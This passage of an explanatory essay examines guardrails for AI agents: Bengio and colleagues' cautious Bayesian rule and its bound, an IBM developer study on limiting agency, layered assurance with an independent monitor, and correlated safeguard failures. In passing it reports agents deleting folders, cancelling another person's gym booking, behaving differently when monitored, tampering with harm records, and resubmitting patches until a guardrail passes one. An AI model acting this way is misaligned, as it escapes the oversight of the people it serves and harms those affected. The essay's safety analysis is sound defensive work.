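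| How it fails | Nobody asks about the danger, or somebody puts the system in a loop | The harm looks like ordinary work, or happens faster than anyone can respond | The job needs the dangerous permission, or approval becomes a habit |

### A non-agentic guardrail over an agent

One way to combine the approaches is to have an agent do the work and a non-agentic system evaluate each action before the agent takes it. LawZero's planned guardrail would work this way, evaluating another AI system based on its actions, responses and history.

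The hospital would have to decide what happens after the guardrail refuses an action. Scientist AI's rule for withholding answers relies on silence being safe, but Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail over actions needs a cautious default action. Closing the booking page overnight while the phone line stays open would be a better default than leaving the flaw unfixed.

The guardrail also has to deal with its own uncertainty. Suppose it has three theories about the bookings that belong to no account:

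| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance that the patch harms patients |
|---|---|---|
| They are test entries | 60% | 1% |
| They are duplicates | 30% | 5% |
| They are phone bookings | 10% | 99% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 12%. If the hospital blocks anything above 20%, it allows the patch.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious rule. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, although nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee always accepts its most pessimistic member's estimate, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may end up following a very implausible theory. The proposed rule therefore considers only theories that the data still support to some degree:

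1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Take the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives, and block the action if it is over the limit.

If α is 0.05, the phone-booking theory stays in because its 10% is more than 5% of the total. The estimate of harm is then 99%, and the guardrail blocks the patch. If α is 0.2, the theory drops out. The highest remaining estimate of harm is then 5%, and the guardrail allows the patch.

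### The bound and its conditions

The paper proves that the true chance of harm is unlikely to exceed this estimate. Let H be the harmful event, x the proposed action and its context, D the data so far, and τ* the true theory. Let p* be the probability that the guardrail gave the true theory before seeing any data, and let I_α be the set of theories that step 2 keeps. If α is less than δ × p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

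P(H | x, D, τ*) ≤ the highest value of P(H | x, D, τ) for any τ in I_α

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, so the data will rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ × p* is at most δ. As long as that probability stays at or above δ × p*, it is also above α, so step 2 keeps the theory. The highest estimate among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

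A strong guarantee requires a lot of caution. Suppose the hospital wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, and the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. The guardrail would have to consider very improbable theories, some of which might predict disaster from almost any patch. The designers also don't know p*, so they can't be sure their α is small enough.

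The paper has a simpler version for independent samples from one fixed source. With enough such data, the guardrail needs only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. In the hospital example that is the phone-booking theory, at 0.1 × 0.99. But the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent.

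The general bound requires the guardrail to consider the true theory and give it a probability above zero. The theories must also be countable, meaning that one could number them in a list. This is a mild requirement, because even the set of all possible computer programs is countable. Harm must be a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. The guardrail must also calculate the probabilities correctly, whereas a neural network would only approximate them.

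The main objection, from *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, is that the first of these conditions is hard to confirm for a system with broad uses. If the 6,000 bookings count as junk under every theory the guardrail considers, it will approve the patch even when it relies on the most pessimistic theory. The essay also says there is no fallback if the condition fails.

That is slightly too harsh, because the 2024 paper sketches one for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the guardrail comes to favour the theories that fit the data most closely. But a theory can fit nearly all the data and still be wrong about phone bookings, so this doesn't restore the bound on harm. The objection seems right about general-purpose guardrails. A guardrail for one hospital's database has a better chance of including the true theory, since engineers can list most of the ways a booking gets into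 the system.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game. An agent repeatedly pulled one of ten levers on a slot machine and learned from the payouts which levers paid well. A payout above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often caused explosions. At values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

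In the game, even a guardrail that knew the true theory also often let the agent die when it allowed a 10% risk per pull, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of death. This matters for any guardrail that sets a limit for each action. A hospital that accepted a 10% risk for each patch would probably have an accident within seven patches.

The 2026 design for Scientist AI averages over theories, and is cautious partly because it compares the risk with and without an action. If patients had a 1% risk of losing bookings without the patch and a 12% risk with it, the patch would raise the log-odds of that loss by about 2.6. This exceeds the threshold of 2 from the toxin example, so the design would block the patch without relying on the most pessimistic theory.

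The cautious rule also helps if an agent might tamper with the evidence. Suppose the hospital counts a harm whenever its software records a lost booking. As long as the recording works, the data fit two theories equally well, that the harm is a patient losing a booking and that the harm is the software recording a lost booking. With a small enough α, the guardrail would very probably keep both theories. If disabling the recording is also harmful under the theory about real losses, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it.

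### Limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and goals

Companies that already run agents can't wait for a proven guardrail, and many give their agents less freedom instead. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then drew a diagram of one risk they had tried to reduce, with causes on one side, consequences on the other, and the controls they had applied to both.

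One developer reported that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". The developers used many ordinary safeguards, such as checking an agent's output and filtering sensitive data, and they also often made their agents safer by making them less agentic.

| What developers limited | How many described it | What it could mean for the hospital |
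|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 of 35 | The agent follows a fixed sequence of steps for every patch |
| Tools and surroundings | 8 of 35 | The agent can't delete bookings, or the hospital can undo whatever it does |
| Autonomy | 7 of 35 | The agent asks a person before it deletes anything |
| Goals | 5 of 35 | The agent must close this one flaw, not improve security in general |

These numbers count the developers who brought up each control, so others may have used it without mentioning it.

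The limits have drawbacks. Twelve developers said that reducing risk could make an agent perform worse, and 22 mentioned the engineering work involved. An agent that follows a fixed sequence is more predictable, but it can't respond well to a flaw that nobody planned for. Some actions, such as sending a message to a patient, are also impossible to undo.

Controls can be unreliable too. Seventeen developers worried about inconsistent controls, many of which themselves ran on language models. Eight were concerned that agents would break rules in their instructions. This gives the hospital a reason to remove the permission to delete bookings from the agent's database account instead of relying on an instruction not to delete them.

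The interviews also show why a company should settle responsibility in advance. Fifteen developers described risks they considered outside their responsibility or that came from another team's component. One thought an office worker would be to blame if the agent failed, while another said nobody should fire an employee for an agent's mistake. Before he approved anything, Tomas would want to know which view his hospital took.

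The study covers one company and relies on developers' accounts of their own work, and everyone interviewed had already tried to reduce such risks. It did not measure whether the controls prevented accidents, so it is good evidence that developers limit agency to improve safety, but not of how much safety improves. The controls also do not change the model's goals. They protect well against a clumsy clean-up, but less well against a very capable agent that looks for ways around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

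### Layered assurance

A more ambitious plan combines all these safeguards in one system. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) propose that people first set the goal, the limits, the harms to avoid and the decisions that need human approval. A scaffold then plans and proposes actions, and a harness, the software that controls the agent's tools and permissions, decides whether to carry them out.

Before an action with serious consequences, the harness collects evidence from sources including a supervisory model such as the Predictor, ordinary software checks, independent verifiers and checks on current conditions. It can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

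Lu and Bengio also use a software patch as an example. Their Predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new security weakness. None of these estimates covers lost bookings, so the Predictor might approve the hospital's patch. An ordinary check could still catch the fault, even if nobody had thought of phone bookings. If the harness ran the patch on a full copy of the real database and counted the bookings before and after, it would find 6,000 missing.

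The plan includes a monitor that works separately from the agent. It receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to people by another route, so the agent cannot directly alter the monitor's records. This is useful if agents behave better when they detect monitoring. Lu and Bengio also want organisations and countries to collect evidence in comparable forms, so that hospitals can learn of a near miss at another hospital before they install the same patch.

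They describe a real case that resembles the hospital example. According to ABC News, an Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. The man asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A permission check by the gym would have prevented the cancellation whichever model the agent ran on. So would a harness that asked the user before changing someone else's booking.

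Lu and Bengio report no tests of the whole arrangement and no estimate of its cost. A large hospital might be able to afford it for a patient database, but a gym probably couldn't. Bengio's organisation is developing the Predictor, so it would help if people with no stake in the design ran the tests.

### Checks that fail together

Adding safeguards helps much less if they all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures always coincide, the same as with a single safeguard.

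Suppose the hospital has three safeguards: a Predictor that checks each patch, a monitor that watches the installation, and Tomas. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous patches, only 0.1% get past all three. But suppose the monitor uses the Predictor's estimates, and Tomas reads them before he approves a patch. If the monitor and Tomas each have a 90% chance of missing a dangerous patch that the Predictor missed, and these chances are otherwise independent, the combined miss rate is at least 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%, which is only slightly better than the 10% miss rate of a single safeguard.

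Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety methods against seven ways they can fail. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including learning from human feedback, shared nearly all the same weaknesses. Scientist AI avoided four of the seven failures, including the danger that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. This supports using it as a guardrail, because a guardrail built from the same kind of model as the agent might have the same faults. The comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They also leave open whether a non-agentic guardrail could collude with an agent.

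A guardrail that fails for different reasons from the agent can still be a single point of failure. If 500 hospitals relied on the same Predictor, and it had learned to treat bookings made without an account as junk, they could all lose bookings in the same week. A second Predictor trained on the same data might make the same mistake. The safety argument for Scientist AI also doesn't cover Predictors that interact.

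An agent can also get past a guardrail by trying repeatedly. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 harmful patches, and the agent keeps submitting new versions of a harmful patch until one gets through. If the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. The agent may do this without intending harm, just to finish the job. Training could make this worse by rewarding the agent for getting patches approved. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The hospital could reduce the danger by sending a patch to a person after two refusals.

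The most useful additional safeguards are therefore those that don't depend on a prediction. A database account that can't delete bookings and a count of the bookings on a full copy both work even if the Predictor is wrong. If everything else failed, a backup taken just before the patch would limit the loss to a few minutes' bookings, as long as the agent didn't have permission to delete it.
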